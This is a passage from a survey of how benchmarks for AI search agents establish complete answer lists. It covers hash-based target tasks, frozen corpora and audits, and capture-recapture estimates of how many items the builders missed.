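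$$\text{Ans}(q, C) = \bigcup_{c \in C} \text{Ans}(q, c)$$

Suppose the question asks for datasets that test multi-step question answering, and the collection has three passages. If the first passage names dataset A, the second names none and the third names A and B, the gold set is {A, B}. Another such dataset may exist elsewhere, but it doesn't count because the question covers only what the collection supports.

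Checking every question against every passage soon becomes laborious. With 1,000 passages, the benchmark's 362 questions would require 362,000 decisions. Zhu and colleagues therefore had a language model judge every pair and discard the clear negatives. People then checked the remaining pairs and revised about 10% of the model's labels.

This procedure catches wrong items better than missing ones, since people don't see the pairs that the model discards. If the model wrongly discards 5% of the supporting passages, an item that appears in only one passage has a 5% chance of being lost, compared with 0.25% for an item that appears in two, if the errors are independent. As on the web, the gold set is most likely to omit obscure items. Builders could estimate how many pairs were wrongly discarded by having people judge a random sample of them, as the TREC Legal Track did with emails that no team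 had submitted.

Zhu and colleagues then added many unrelated documents to make the search harder. They chose these partly by word overlap with the original papers, which doesn't establish that the added documents contain no new answers. One of their example questions asks how many documents mention the Transformer, a type of neural network, and almost any added machine learning paper might mention it. They removed overly generic questions after the expansion, which helps, but the enlarged collection no longer has a label for every passage.

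Bertsch and colleagues took exhaustive labels for the other half of their benchmark from fans of *Critical Role*, a show whose cast plays the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. The fans recorded the dice rolls and spells in each episode by hand, with several rounds of checking. Someone still has to decide what counts, because the players sometimes revise earlier events, for example by undoing a spell cast in a previous scene.

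### VERITAS: finding an item by its hash

None of the three designs uses the open web. Wu and colleagues, who described the evaluation paradox that people can't compile complete answers to open-ended questions, tried to use real websites in VERITAS, published in June 2026. The agent searches them but returns only one item, which it can identify only by checking candidates against a code.

The code comes from a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length. VERITAS uses MD5, whose output has 32 characters. Anyone can quickly calculate the hash of a name, but the only practical way to find an unknown name from its hash is to guess names and hash them.

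In one task, the agent gets a hash beginning "f302f2" and has to list all of Google's models on Hugging Face, hash each name and return the one that matches, google/multiberts-seed_17.

An agent could use an ordinary condition as a search query. Wu and colleagues give the example of a ballad by the singer Jay Chou from 2003 that lasts over four minutes and features piano. Typing that description into a search engine could produce a short list of candidates. A hash, however, has no connection with the meaning of the name, and changing one letter of the name produces a completely different hash. Searching for the hash therefore finds nothing unless someone has published it next to the answer.

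The design has two advantages over a gold set. The grader compares only one string. The builder also needs to know only one qualifying item, so an agent doesn't lose marks for finding items the builder missed.

### The expected cost and the chance of success

Suppose a source has $N$ items in random order and $k$ of them match the given hashes. The $k$ targets divide the other $N-k$ items into $k+1$ groups: those before the first target, those between targets and those after the last. On average, each group has $(N-k)/(k+1)$ items. An agent that checks one item at a time can skip only the group after the last target, so the expected number of checks is

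$$N - \frac{N-k}{k+1} = \frac{k(N+1)}{k+1}$$

For 100 items, this is about 51 checks with one target, 81 with four and 95 with sixteen.

If the agent can check only $T$ items, its chance of finding all $k$ targets is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{T-j}{N-j} \approx \left(\frac{T}{N}\right)^k$$

An agent that can check half the items has a 50% chance of finding a single target, but only about a 6% chance of finding all the targets when there are four. Builders can therefore make a task harder by adding targets or enlarging the source. With one target, searching seven sources of equal size instead of one cuts the chance of success to a seventh.

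Wu and colleagues divide the tasks into four tiers:

| Tier | What the agent has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | List one source and hash the names | Google's models on Hugging Face |
| Medium | Complete seven listings and find the one result with the given hash | A version number of the software package numpy |
| Hard | Look up a detail for every item and hash the detail | The first line of every song by KAF |
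| Extra Hard | Solve seven complex listings and find which of the seven formatted answers has the given hash | A requirement of one software package, with its metadata |

They tested nine models on the upper three tiers, giving each model four attempts per task. The strongest were GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, released that November. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved at least once.

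| Model | Medium | Hard | Extra Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 32.7% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.0% | 36.7% | 6.7% |
| Seven other models | 2.5–17.9% | 2.4–14.3% | 0–3.6% |

These models are now about a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. Four of the nine models did better on Hard than on Medium, although Wu and colleagues write that success falls from Medium to Hard to Extra Hard for every model. Judging by the percentages, each tier has only about 30 to 50 tasks, so chance may explain some of these exceptions.

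### Whether finding one item is equivalent to listing them all

Wu and colleagues argue that these tasks are computationally equivalent to listing the whole set, because the expected work for both grows in proportion to $N$. The growth rate is the same, but finding one target takes about half the work on average, because an agent that checks items as it finds them can stop when it reaches the target. An agent that never collects more than half the list would solve half of these tasks but fail exact-set match every time.

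If the target is a random member of the list, the chance of finding it equals the share of the list that the agent checks. The success rate over many single-target tasks therefore measures average recall. With $k$ targets, the chance of finding them all is approximately the average of $X^k$ over runs, where $X$ is the share of the list that a run checks. As $k$ grows, this average approaches the share of runs that check the entire list.

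Wu and colleagues tested their claim by giving Gemini 3 Pro different numbers of targets. The last row of the table shows what the formula $(T/N)^k$ would predict if every run covered 43% of the list.

| Targets | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed success | 43.0% | 32.6% | 29.1% | 26.7% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Prediction | 43.0% | 18.5% | 3.4% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | – |

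They conclude that the results match the formula, but the formula predicts far too little success when there is more than one target. A better explanation, which they also mention, is that runs differ greatly in how much of the list they covered. About a fifth probably covered all of it, while many others covered little.

The experiment supports using 16 targets as a substitute for a full list. The perfect agreement at 22.1% is partly luck, since the percentages are consistent with only 86 trials, which would give a margin of error of roughly nine points. But the example tasks from the main benchmark have one target each, and Gemini succeeded almost twice as often with one target as when it had to produce the full list.

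An agent can also use a hash to check whether it has finished, which it can't do with an open-ended list. Wu and colleagues therefore let the agent run code only once. It has to collect all its candidates before checking any of them, so it must decide for itself when to stop searching. This rule is sensible, but they can't impose it on commercial products such as ChatGPT, so they left those products out.

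The rule doesn't prevent guessing. The answer to the Medium example is "1.19.5". An agent that suspected the answer was a version number could use its single run of code to hash every combination from 0.0.0 to 99.99.99, a million strings, within seconds and without visiting a website. Builders should choose targets that are too long or unusual to guess.

Builders must also make sure that no other item matches. Two different names almost never have the same MD5 hash, since there are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible hashes, but two items can share the same text. In the Hard example, a live recording of KAF's song would probably have the same first line as the studio version, and either title would then be a correct answer. The builder can only rule this out by knowing about both recordings, which brings back part of the completeness problem. An agent can also find the right line and still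 fail, because a different punctuation mark changes the hash.

VERITAS also leaves out much of the judgment that a real list requires. An agent looking for a hashed Taylor Swift concert doesn't have to decide whether festival appearances count. It can include them, and any number of concerts by other singers, because the score doesn't penalize wrong candidates and so doesn't measure precision.

Finally, the builder can choose targets only from the items they know about. If their list omits concerts in small venues, none of those concerts will be a target. An agent that searches only well-known sources will still do well, because success with one target measures recall only of the items the builder knows about. VERITAS stops penalising agents for finding items the builder missed, but it can't reward them for it.

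In practice, many of the tasks do not require gathering scattered information. Wu and colleagues publish a successful run in which the agent made one web search and then got the list of Google's models from a single Hugging Face address. A builder could have made an ordinary gold set from the same address. The approach would be more valuable for subjects like KAF's radio programmes, where no such list exists.

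### Whether scores carry over to open-web lists

The artificiality of constructed tasks would be justified if they predicted how well agents compile real lists. Researchers could test this directly by running many agents on both constructed and open-web tasks, using carefully audited gold sets for the latter, and comparing the rankings. Wu and colleagues ran some of the same models on VERITAS and WideSearch, but they published a comparison only of effort, not of success. The models made 1.4 to 4.2 times as many tool calls on VERITAS, which could reflect more thorough searching or agents getting stuck.

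The indirect evidence is mixed. Bertsch and colleagues found that many models scored about the same on the generated records as on the *Critical Role* transcripts when the inputs were equally long. One exception was DeepSeek-R1, which beat GPT-5 nano and o4-mini on the transcripts but did worse than random guessing on the generated records, largely because it often used up its output limit before answering.

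Scores don't always carry over between constructed tasks either. GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR, where a model must find one particular item among several similar ones hidden in a long conversation. But on generated records of 256,000 tokens, it attempted only 32% of the questions and answered about 17% of the total correctly. The older GPT-5 attempted 83% and answered about 37% correctly.

Lee and colleagues tested agents on their 50 generated websites and on 50 real ones. They measured the share of page addresses reported by each agent that worked, which is closer to precision than to recall. With the same Gemini model behind both agents, Browser-use scored 95% on the generated sites and 94% on the real ones, while SeeAct scored 46% on the generated sites and 98% on the real ones. With GPT-4.1 mini on the generated sites, SeeAct rose to over 99% and Browser-use fell to 46%. Testing only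 one combination on the generated sites could have misled a developer about either agent.

Generated websites can also lack the problems that make real ones difficult. Lee and colleagues' agent checks whether links work before following them. Removing this check lowered its score on the generated sites by only two points, because those sites have few broken links. They expect the check to matter more on live websites, which have more broken links.

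Reading a long text is also a different skill from searching. When Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool and up to five steps to answer questions about one *Critical Role* episode, it scored 16 points lower than when it read the whole transcript. A high score on a long-text benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a search agent will find every answer on the web.

Constructed tasks are best for isolating a particular skill, such as counting records or following every link, because the builder can be sure that an omission is the agent's error. They are much less useful for choosing an agent to compile real lists. The results for DeepSeek-R1 and SeeAct show that even a very low score on a constructed task doesn't reliably predict failure on a more realistic one.

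Builders can use real questions and still get some of the certainty by using known items as hidden checks. For the Taylor Swift question, they could pick 20 lesser-known concerts from a promoter's records, confirm that each one appears somewhere online, and count how many an agent includes in its list. This needs no complete gold set and doesn't penalise the agent for other concerts it finds. Twenty concerts would give only a rough estimate of recall for a single question, but the average across 100 such questions would be much more precise.

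## Whether dated sources and fixed corpora settle completeness

Builders who want to ask real questions can still control the evidence by freezing it, for example by putting a date in the question or saving the pages that support the answer. Freezing stops the correct answer from changing, but it doesn't establish that the builder's list is complete, though some builders treat the list as if it were.

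The Taylor Swift question covers concerts only up to May 1, 2025, so later concerts can't make its answer out of date. But if the builders missed a concert in 2011, the cutoff date won't help them find it. Freezing keeps the set of qualifying items the same, so a gold set that contains 80% of them on the first day will still contain 80% five years later.

The confusion shows most clearly in how builders describe the risks. In their list of limitations, Gupta and colleagues warn about answers that go out of date, but not about lists that were too short from the start. *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark of search questions that start from images, adds a date wherever an answer may change. It treats newly indexed pages as able to make a search harder but not to invalidate the benchmark. But a newly indexed page could show that a gold list of concerts had been incomplete all along.

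*From Retrieval to Customer Context* (2026) distinguishes a fixed corpus from a complete answer set. It compares three AI systems on 30 questions about 9,432 public comments on Cursor, a programming tool. The comments come from a fixed three-month period, and a digital fingerprint identifies the exact file. When a pilot revealed a mismatch of 123 records between snapshots, the researchers repaired the file and reran every system. Despite this care, they acknowledge that the benchmark has no independent, exhaustive labels showing which comments are relevant to each question.

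Freezing the sources makes a list easier to complete because the work accumulates. If a checker confirms today that a candidate fails a condition, that decision still holds next year, and another team can continue the search where the first one stopped. On the live web, part of every audit goes out of date. If a frozen source is also small, such as the World Bank's figures for 2023, someone can read all of it, and the list is then complete according to that source.

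### Four degrees of freezing

| What the builder fixes | What this prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A date in the question | Later events change the answer | The source revises its figures for that date |
| A named edition of a source | Revisions change the answer | The edition disappears from the web |
| An archived copy of a page | The page changes or disappears | Agents search other pages, which still change |
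| A fixed corpus that all agents search | Agents see different pages and search results | Nobody has found every qualifying item in the corpus |

An omission that the builders made when they compiled the list survives all four.

Gupta and colleagues designed every DeepSearchQA question to include a date or refer to a source that doesn't change. The answers to some dated questions can still change. One question asks in which years from 2020 to 2023 NVIDIA's share price rose by more than 125% and the US economy grew by more than 2.5%, according to two websites. Statistical agencies revise growth figures long after the year ends. If a revision raises a year's growth from 2.5% to 2.9%, that year can enter the answer even though the question's dates haven't changed.

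Naming the edition of a source closes this gap. Another DeepSearchQA question, about English cities, specifies the 2023 Hometrack 65 city price index, the Ordnance Survey's 2023 data on green space and an employment survey for January to December 2022, so an agent that uses a later index is answering a different question.

*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) shows how much a large source can change between editions. The project froze an edition of PubMed, an index of biomedical research, with 39,994,988 records. By early October 2026, update files had replaced 1,301,505 records, deleted 2,326 and added about 1.2 million. When the researchers reran their program with the updates, it chose the same twenty emerging topics, but eight changed position. A gold set of individual papers would have been much more sensitive, since one deleted or reclassified record is enough to change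 it.

### Saving pages at the right time

Archived copies preserve the evidence for items already on the list. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on 77 everyday online tasks, had a judge score the same finished answers again after 20 and 30 days, because a correct claim about a price or a review count can lose its support when the page changes. With a saved copy, the judge could still see what the agent saw.

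Lee and colleagues save the state of real websites for BaRA, their study of agents that collect text, images and videos. They load each page in the reference set once, extract its text and media URLs, and record the time in a public file. They score every agent against this reference, so the answer key stays the same even if a site changes.

Lee and colleagues build the reference after an agent has visited the site, which may have changed by then. If the site has removed a photograph that the agent found, the photograph counts as an error and lowers the agent's precision. Loading a page once may also miss media that appear late. Lee and colleagues have their own agent retry pages partly because another attempt can reveal such content. Their timestamped reference records what one visit found, which may be less than the page contained at the time.

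*ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that predict events, explains that using publication dates to reconstruct an earlier state of the web fails in two ways. This method drops undated pages, even if they existed at the time, and keeps pages whose contents changed later. For example, a website may replace a match preview with the final score but leave the original date. The benchmark avoids both errors by running its searches at the chosen time and saving the results.

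Public archives only partly help establish completeness. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of websites, limits how many requests an agent can make and returns errors for pages it never saved. An archive can therefore support including an item in the answer set much better than excluding one.

### A corpus built around known answers

A fixed corpus goes further, because every agent searches the same documents. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built one for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult web questions with short answers. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find supporting pages. o3 failed on 124 questions, and another 137 had at least one page that the team couldn't download. Student annotators then checked the remaining 1,005, searching for at least 20 more minutes when the evidence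 fell short. The final set contains 830 questions.

To make the search difficult, the team also had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and saved web results for them. The finished corpus has 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 supporting documents and 76 distractors per question.

This setup is useful for finding out why agents fail. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave six agents the same corpus and search tool. Accuracy ranged from 38.0% to 74.1%. For five of the agents, more than half of the failures were on questions where the agent never retrieved a document containing the answer. On the live web, it would have been harder to separate an agent's bad searches from changes in the search engine.

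The corpus is much weaker evidence that an answer is the only one. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, it answered 93.49% of the questions correctly, and people confirmed that the documents also supported the answers to the rest. This shows that the documents are enough to support the known answers, but it doesn't rule out other answers. Annotators found some, and the team removed 13 questions with ambiguous or multiple answers. One asked for the username of a story's author, but the forum credited three.

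For list questions, a corpus built this way would make the completeness check circular. Builders who have never heard of a concert won't look for pages about it, so those pages enter the corpus only by chance. Agents then search the corpus and find nothing new, which seems to confirm the list. If an agent remembers the concert from its training and includes it, the grader marks a correct answer wrong.

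Enlarging the corpus reduces the circularity, but the new documents then need checking. Chen and colleagues added documents from a general web collection, which brought the total to 9,771,311, nearly a hundred times the original size (they say ten times). Nobody had judged the new documents, so they counted all of them as irrelevant. The share of known evidence that the best search tool placed in its top five results fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new documents may contain useful evidence.

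*Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) describes the original corpus as too small to represent web search and uses Wikipedia instead. *CORE* (2026) runs this test on a snapshot from November 1, 2023, dropping articles shorter than 200 characters and truncating the rest at 200,000. This is probably harmless for questions with one answer, but truncating a very long article could remove the last members of an exhaustive list.

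### How CMASS checks a set

CMASS avoids the circular argument by using documents that nobody chose for the questions. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues moved existing questions onto ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents that NVIDIA assembled for training language models, and added no outside documents to make a question answerable. The collection may well contain pages about members that the original builders missed, so searching it for those members is a real test of completeness.

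Version 1.0, released in October 2026, puts each question through these steps:

1. An agent splits the question into separate facts and searches the corpus for documents that support each one.
2. An auditor agent checks every condition and looks for missing members, inspecting the top 50 results for each query.
3. If the audit finds a fault, a revising agent searches for the evidence again. If that fails, it makes the smallest edit that the rules for that benchmark allow.
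4. A hunter agent tries to refute the answer by finding missing or wrong members, conflicting values or another reading of the question.
5. A verifier agent reads the passages that the hunter cites and decides whether they refute the answer. A confirmed refutation allows one more repair, and a second one removes the question.
6. One of the paper's authors reviews the evidence and accepts the question, returns it for changes or rejects it.
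7. Except for one benchmark whose answers the revisers may not change, another agent rereads the documents and searches for omissions.

Any repair sends the question back through the audit, so approval of one wording never carries over to another.

Two hunter agents work separately on aggregates, such as counts, and on answers that the team has changed. One starts from list documents and the other from named candidates. This is a sensible use of a second agent because the two are less likely to repeat the same search. The human reviewer can then challenge individual conditions. For one question about two magazine articles, the review screen listed seven conditions and flagged three as only partly supported because no document identified the magazine.

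A document that lists every member or gives the total is the best of the three grounds for accepting a set as complete. It applies to fewer questions than it seems to, because the team removes any question that one document can fully answer. A full list therefore helps only if the agent must look elsewhere for some of the conditions, such as the geography of each US state.

Builders can also argue that an answer set is complete because checkers examined every member of a fixed domain one by one. In this case a frozen source nearly settles completeness, since the checkers can decide every case and their decisions stay valid. They still need evidence for each member.

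The last ground for calling a set complete is a recorded search that leaves no plausible candidate unresolved. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues say this isn't proof. All the agents search the corpus by keyword, so they can all miss a document that describes a member in unusual terms. The hunter may use the live web for leads, which should help because a name found there can become a query. The reviewer can catch a bad decision about a candidate but can't assess a candidate that no agent found.

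Checking the whole corpus would be expensive because it contains about 410.6 billion tokens. At ten cents per million tokens, a model could read it once for about $41,000. Reading it separately for each of the 39 DeepSearchQA questions with set answers would cost about $1.6 million. A keyword filter would reduce the cost but reintroduce the risk of missing passages with unusual wording.

The paper doesn't report how many sets passed on each ground. These counts would be among the most useful numbers to publish, because a set with a known total deserves much more trust than one whose completeness rests on a search.

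### What the team did with incomplete lists

CMASS also defines completeness strictly, so its checkers can't drop a known member of the answer set just because the corpus lacks evidence for it. They have to find the evidence, or else change or discard the question. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues, who labelled every passage in a small collection, count only the answers that the collection supports.

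The gold answer to one question was a list of the months from 2020 to 2023 that met a condition in a US government series of gasoline prices. The list included August and September 2023, but the table in the corpus ended in April 2023. The team shortened the period to 2020–2022, for which it had evidence on every month. The audit found a gap in the corpus but no error in the answer, so the original list may have been correct.

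In the audit's other examples, the team also preferred to change the question. Changing "siblings" to "sisters" excluded Louisa May Alcott's short-lived brother and kept the count at two, and the words "in an NBA season" kept Sasha Vezenkov off the original list of three players. Margaret Atwood's Booker count was outdated, but the rules didn't allow a new answer, so the team excluded the question.

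The paper describes ten audit examples, none of which ends with a new member on a list. The counts for the whole release show how often the team made each kind of change. Each question appears in only one column, so a question whose answer and wording both changed is counted under the answer change.

| Source of the questions | Total | Unchanged | Reworded | Condition removed | Narrowed | Answer changed |
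|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 204 | 144 | 13 | 0 | 47 | 0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 80 | 37 | 15 | 10 | 17 | 1 |
| Total Recall QA | 68 | 31 | 5 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| DeepSearchQA | 71 | 31 | 9 | 13 | 12 | 6 |
| All | 423 | 243 | 42 | 23 | 92 | 23 |

The team narrowed questions four times as often as it changed answers. But most of the narrowed questions were in HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents, and BrowseComp-Plus. In both, the team could change answers only to correct typos. In the two benchmarks that ask for sets or calculations from sets, it narrowed 28 questions and changed 22 answers.

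Even when an answer changed, it did not always become a longer list. The total fell from eight to seven in the question that had wrongly counted Kentucky. Another question asked for the earliest year among films already limited to 1958, so the revisers changed it to ask when the films' series had begun, and the answer became 1930.

Narrowing the question is a reasonable repair when the wording was vague, as in the basketball question. It is less satisfactory when the wording was clear and the builders missed someone. Alcott's brother was the hardest sibling to find, and he is no longer in the answer set. If builders repeatedly remove members they overlooked, their benchmark loses the cases where a thorough agent could have done better than they did.

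These counts aren't error rates for the original benchmarks. The 180 edited questions include some with correct answers that lacked evidence in the corpus, and others with only a spelling mistake. The table also omits every excluded question, including the one about Atwood. To measure the error rate, researchers would have to draw a random sample of the original questions, check each against all available evidence and count only the answers that were wrong as first published.

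### What freezing costs

CMASS keeps only 71 of DeepSearchQA's 900 questions and 80 of the 830 in BrowseComp-Plus. Some questions are excluded because the corpus lacks the evidence, but the keyword search may also miss a document that is there, and one unresolved candidate is enough to exclude a question. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues accept that the selection can change the mix of questions and their difficulty. Questions about well-documented subjects are probably more likely to be kept, although obscure subjects are the hardest test of an exhaustive search.

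Chen and colleagues lost about a third of BrowseComp's questions, including 42 that required distances from Google Maps, which saved pages couldn't replace. Some of the lost questions may be recoverable. *UniACE* (2026) used agents built on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 to look for working pages for questions that BrowseComp-Plus had dropped because the original pages were unavailable.

Freezing a corpus also preserves any conflicts between documents from different times. One DeepSearchQA answer put an exoplanet 520 light-years away, while documents in ClimbMix gave about 460, 500 or 650. The CMASS team dropped the exact distances and asked only for the order of six planets, which was the same for all three figures.

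The corpus will drift further from the live web over time. Researchers can move the questions to a newer collection, but they then have to verify the answers and evidence again. They also cannot freeze what a model remembers. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 70.4% of the CMASS questions from DeepSearchQA exactly right without searching. If a model learned about a new member after NVIDIA assembled the corpus, it may return that member, because nothing in an undated question excludes it.

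Builders can reduce this problem by telling the agent how to treat the source. *ClosureBench* (2026) gives a model the same facts with different instructions about whether to treat them as complete. A benchmark with a frozen corpus could similarly state whether answers should include every member that exists or only those that the documents support. The agent would then have a rule for members it has learned about from outside the corpus.

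## Whether the number of missing items can be estimated

Some researchers think benchmark builders can estimate how many items they have missed by comparing independent searches. The less the lists from two separate searchers overlap, the more items probably remain unfound. The main objection is that the overlap can't reveal items that neither person could have reached.

The capture-recapture technique comes from counting animals. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of a biologist who marks seven fish, releases them, and later finds marks on 40% of a second catch. If the marked fish have mixed with the others, those seven are about 40% of the population, so there are about 17 fish. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, apply the same reasoning to searches for research papers. They find it surprising that reviewers don't routinely estimate how many papers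 they missed.

### The estimate from two searches

Suppose that $N$ items qualify. One search finds $a$ of them, another finds $b$, and $m$ items appear in both. The first search found a share $a/N$ of all the items. If every item was equally easy to find, it should also have found about that share of the second search's items:

$$\frac{m}{b} \approx \frac{a}{N} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat N = \frac{ab}{m}$$

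Suppose two annotators search for a band's concerts and find 40 and 36, with 32 in common. Their merged list has 40 + 36 − 32 = 44 concerts, and the estimated total is 40 × 36 / 32 = 45. Only one concert seems to be missing, which would put the gold set's coverage at 98%.

Now suppose that 16 more concerts appear only on pages that neither annotator's search method reaches. The true total is 60 and gold coverage is 73%, but the estimate is still 45 because $a$, $b$ and $m$ haven't changed.

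The margin of error does not show how far off the estimate could be either. One of Webster and Kemp's formulas puts the number of missing concerts at 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Even if the number missing were three standard deviations higher, the total would be only about 50 concerts. The margin allows for chance in which concerts each annotator found, but it assumes that all concerts were equally easy to find.

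Builders also have to merge the lists correctly. If they fail to match four concerts because the annotators spelled the venues differently, $m$ drops to 28 and the estimate rises to 51. Wrong items that only one annotator returned also raise the estimate, so the builders should check every item before calculating anything.

### Why shared sources make the estimate too low

An estimate based on the overlap between two annotators' lists can be far too low, even if every item has some chance of being found. Suppose 100 items qualify, and two annotators search independently. Each has a 90% chance of finding each of 50 famous items and a 10% chance of finding each of 50 obscure ones. On average, each annotator finds 50 items, and the two lists share 41. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. The merged list has 59 items, so it looks almost complete even though 41 are missing.

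Two annotators who never communicate still produce overlapping lists because the same items are easy for both to find. Using the same search engine increases the overlap, whether the annotators are people or AI agents.

The estimate can also be too high when searchers use different sources. Suppose a singer gave 60 concerts, half of them in Europe. An annotator with European newspapers finds 27 of the European concerts and 3 of the others, while an annotator with American newspapers finds 3 of the European concerts and 27 of the others. If five concerts are on both lists, the merged list has 55 concerts, but the estimate is 180.

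Giving annotators different sources helps builders find more items, but it makes the overlap between the annotators' answers a poor guide to how many remain. Finding the items matters more than estimating how many are missing, and an estimate that is too high at least leads builders to search again.

### Chao's lower bound

With several searches, builders can allow for some items being harder to find than others. Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, proposed an estimator that needs only the number of items found by exactly one search, $f_1$, and by exactly two, $f_2$. It estimates the number that no search found as

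$$\hat f_0 = \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

The formula assumes that the number of searches finding an item follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If an item turns up in $\lambda$ searches on average, the probabilities that it turns up in zero, one and two searches are $e^{-\lambda}$, $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$ and $\lambda^2 e^{-\lambda}/2$. Squaring the probability for one search and dividing by twice the probability for two gives the probability for zero. If $\lambda$ varies between items, the same calculation gives an underestimate, so the result is a lower bound.

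Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, illustrate it on 2,481 documents, of which 120 were relevant. Four programs learned from a reviewer's decisions which documents to propose next, and a fifth chose at random. After 500 decisions, they had found 92 relevant documents, 40 of them through one program and 33 through two. The estimated total is

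$$92 + \frac{40^2}{2 \times 33} \approx 116$$

with a 95% confidence interval of 103 to 145, which includes the true 120. This was a favourable setting, because the random program gave every relevant document some chance of turning up. No web search does that.

The Poisson assumption also requires each search to have only a small chance of finding a given item, but good annotators find most items. If three independent searches each find 70% of the items, together they miss 2.7%, but the formula gives about 4%. Multiplying $\hat f_0$ by $(C-1)/C$, where $C$ is the number of searches, removes this error.

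In Saracevic and Kantor's DIALOG experiment, five searchers found 1,897 relevant items, 1,370 of them once and 314 twice. The corrected formula gives about 2,390 missing items, so the searchers may have missed more than half of the relevant items. This estimate is rough because the users judged about half of the retrieved records.

For the 44 concerts, the corrected lower bound is again about 45. The actual total is 60, so the bound is correct, but it doesn't help. *Estimating population sizes with the Rasch model* points out that the odds of an item being unseen have lower bounds but no upper bound. Overlap can therefore give good evidence that a list is incomplete, but it can't establish that the list is complete.

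### An assumption the data can't test

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, make the sceptical case in general terms. Any estimate of this kind needs an assumption about how the items found relate to those not found, and the data can't test it. For two searches, a single number $\theta$ can express the assumption:

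$$\text{missing items} = \theta \times \frac{(a-m)(b-m)}{m}$$

Here $\theta$ is the odds that the second search finds an item the first search found, divided by the odds that it finds an item the first search missed. The searches found 32 concerts in common, 8 only in the first and 4 only in the second. If $\theta$ is 1, the searches are independent and one concert is missing from both lists. If $\theta$ is 16, 16 are missing and the total is 60. Both values fit the observed counts exactly.

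A third search helps somewhat because builders can measure how strongly the first two depend on each other among the items it found, but they must assume that the dependence is the same among the items it missed.

The estimated number of missing items can depend on the choice of model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes how Rücker and colleagues applied two models to the same medical review. One estimated 82 missing articles (95% interval 52 to 128), and the other 127 (86 to 186).

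Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that researchers who can't justify an assumption should not produce an estimate. For a benchmark, publishing the totals for several values of $\theta$ seems more useful, since readers who see no estimate may assume the list is complete.

### Medical reviews and Wikidata

Capture-recapture works best when the sources are finite and the searches fail for different reasons. In *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature* (1996), Spoor, Airey and colleagues looked for clinical trials in one journal, *Diabetic Medicine*, by searching Medline and, separately, going through the journal by hand. The Medline search missed articles that were poorly indexed or had unclear abstracts, while the hand search missed articles through human error. They estimated that there were 160 articles in total (158 to 164), including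 two that both searches had missed.

Broader searches leave more uncertainty. In *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule when searching*, Kastner, Straus and colleagues (2009) used the overlap between four databases to estimate the size of the literature on tools for managing osteoporosis. They had found 1,246 of an estimated 1,838 potentially relevant articles. After they read the full texts, the count was 42 of an estimated 49. In a review of critical care, Lane, Dykeman and colleagues (2013) estimated that they had found only 15% of the potentially available articles but 79% of those that belonged in the review. A coverage estimate is therefore hard to interpret unless the builders say which items it counts.

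These estimates don't show whether the method is accurate, because nobody knows the true totals. *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs* (Luggen, Difallah and colleagues, 2019) tested several estimators on Wikidata classes whose sizes were available elsewhere. It treated each 30-day period as a separate search, which found an item if an edit during that period mentioned it.

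The Good-Turing estimator estimates the total number of items by dividing the number listed by $1 - f_1/n$, where $f_1$ is the number of items observed only once and $n$ is the total number of observations. The table compares its estimated gaps over roughly the last four months with the true gaps, both as percentages of the number of items listed.

| Class | Listed | True size | True gap | Estimated gap |
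|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech municipalities | 6,256 | 6,258 | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Van Gogh paintings | 848 | 864 | 2% | 0.3% |
| Skyscrapers | 4,222 | 4,669 | 11% | 11% |
| Volcanoes | 1,273 | 1,500 | 18% | 7% |
| Hospitals | 10,215 | 12,090 | 18% | 8% |
| Video game consoles | 144 | 184 | 28% | 4% |
| Cathedrals in Mexico | 63 | 93 | 48% | 2% |
| Mountains | 444,222 | 1,000,809 | 125% | 33% |

The estimate was close for municipalities and skyscrapers but too low for the other six classes. The clearest failure was for Mexican cathedrals, where almost a third were missing but the estimate implied that almost none were. A second estimator, which allows for some items being mentioned more often than others, also settled within 2% of the 63 listed cathedrals. But for video game consoles, it gave about twice the number listed, well above the true total.

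Razniewski and colleagues suggest a likely reason for the low estimates. Capture-recapture requires sampling from the real world, not from the list. Someone who corrects a cathedral's construction date in Wikidata is revisiting an item already on the list, so frequent editing can make a class look complete.

Luggen and colleagues also suggest that an estimated gap below 0.1% indicates a complete class and one above 10% an incomplete class. The cathedrals fall between these thresholds, so they remain undecided. With another of their estimators, the rule plausibly labelled French communes complete and waterfalls incomplete. It also labelled supernovae complete, even though astronomers keep discovering them.

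### Sampling the documents nobody has read

Lawyers and medical reviewers can often do better because they start with a fixed set of documents. They read those a program ranks as most likely to be relevant, then randomly sample the rest, as the TREC Legal Track did with emails that no team had submitted. The sample can include relevant documents that every search missed.

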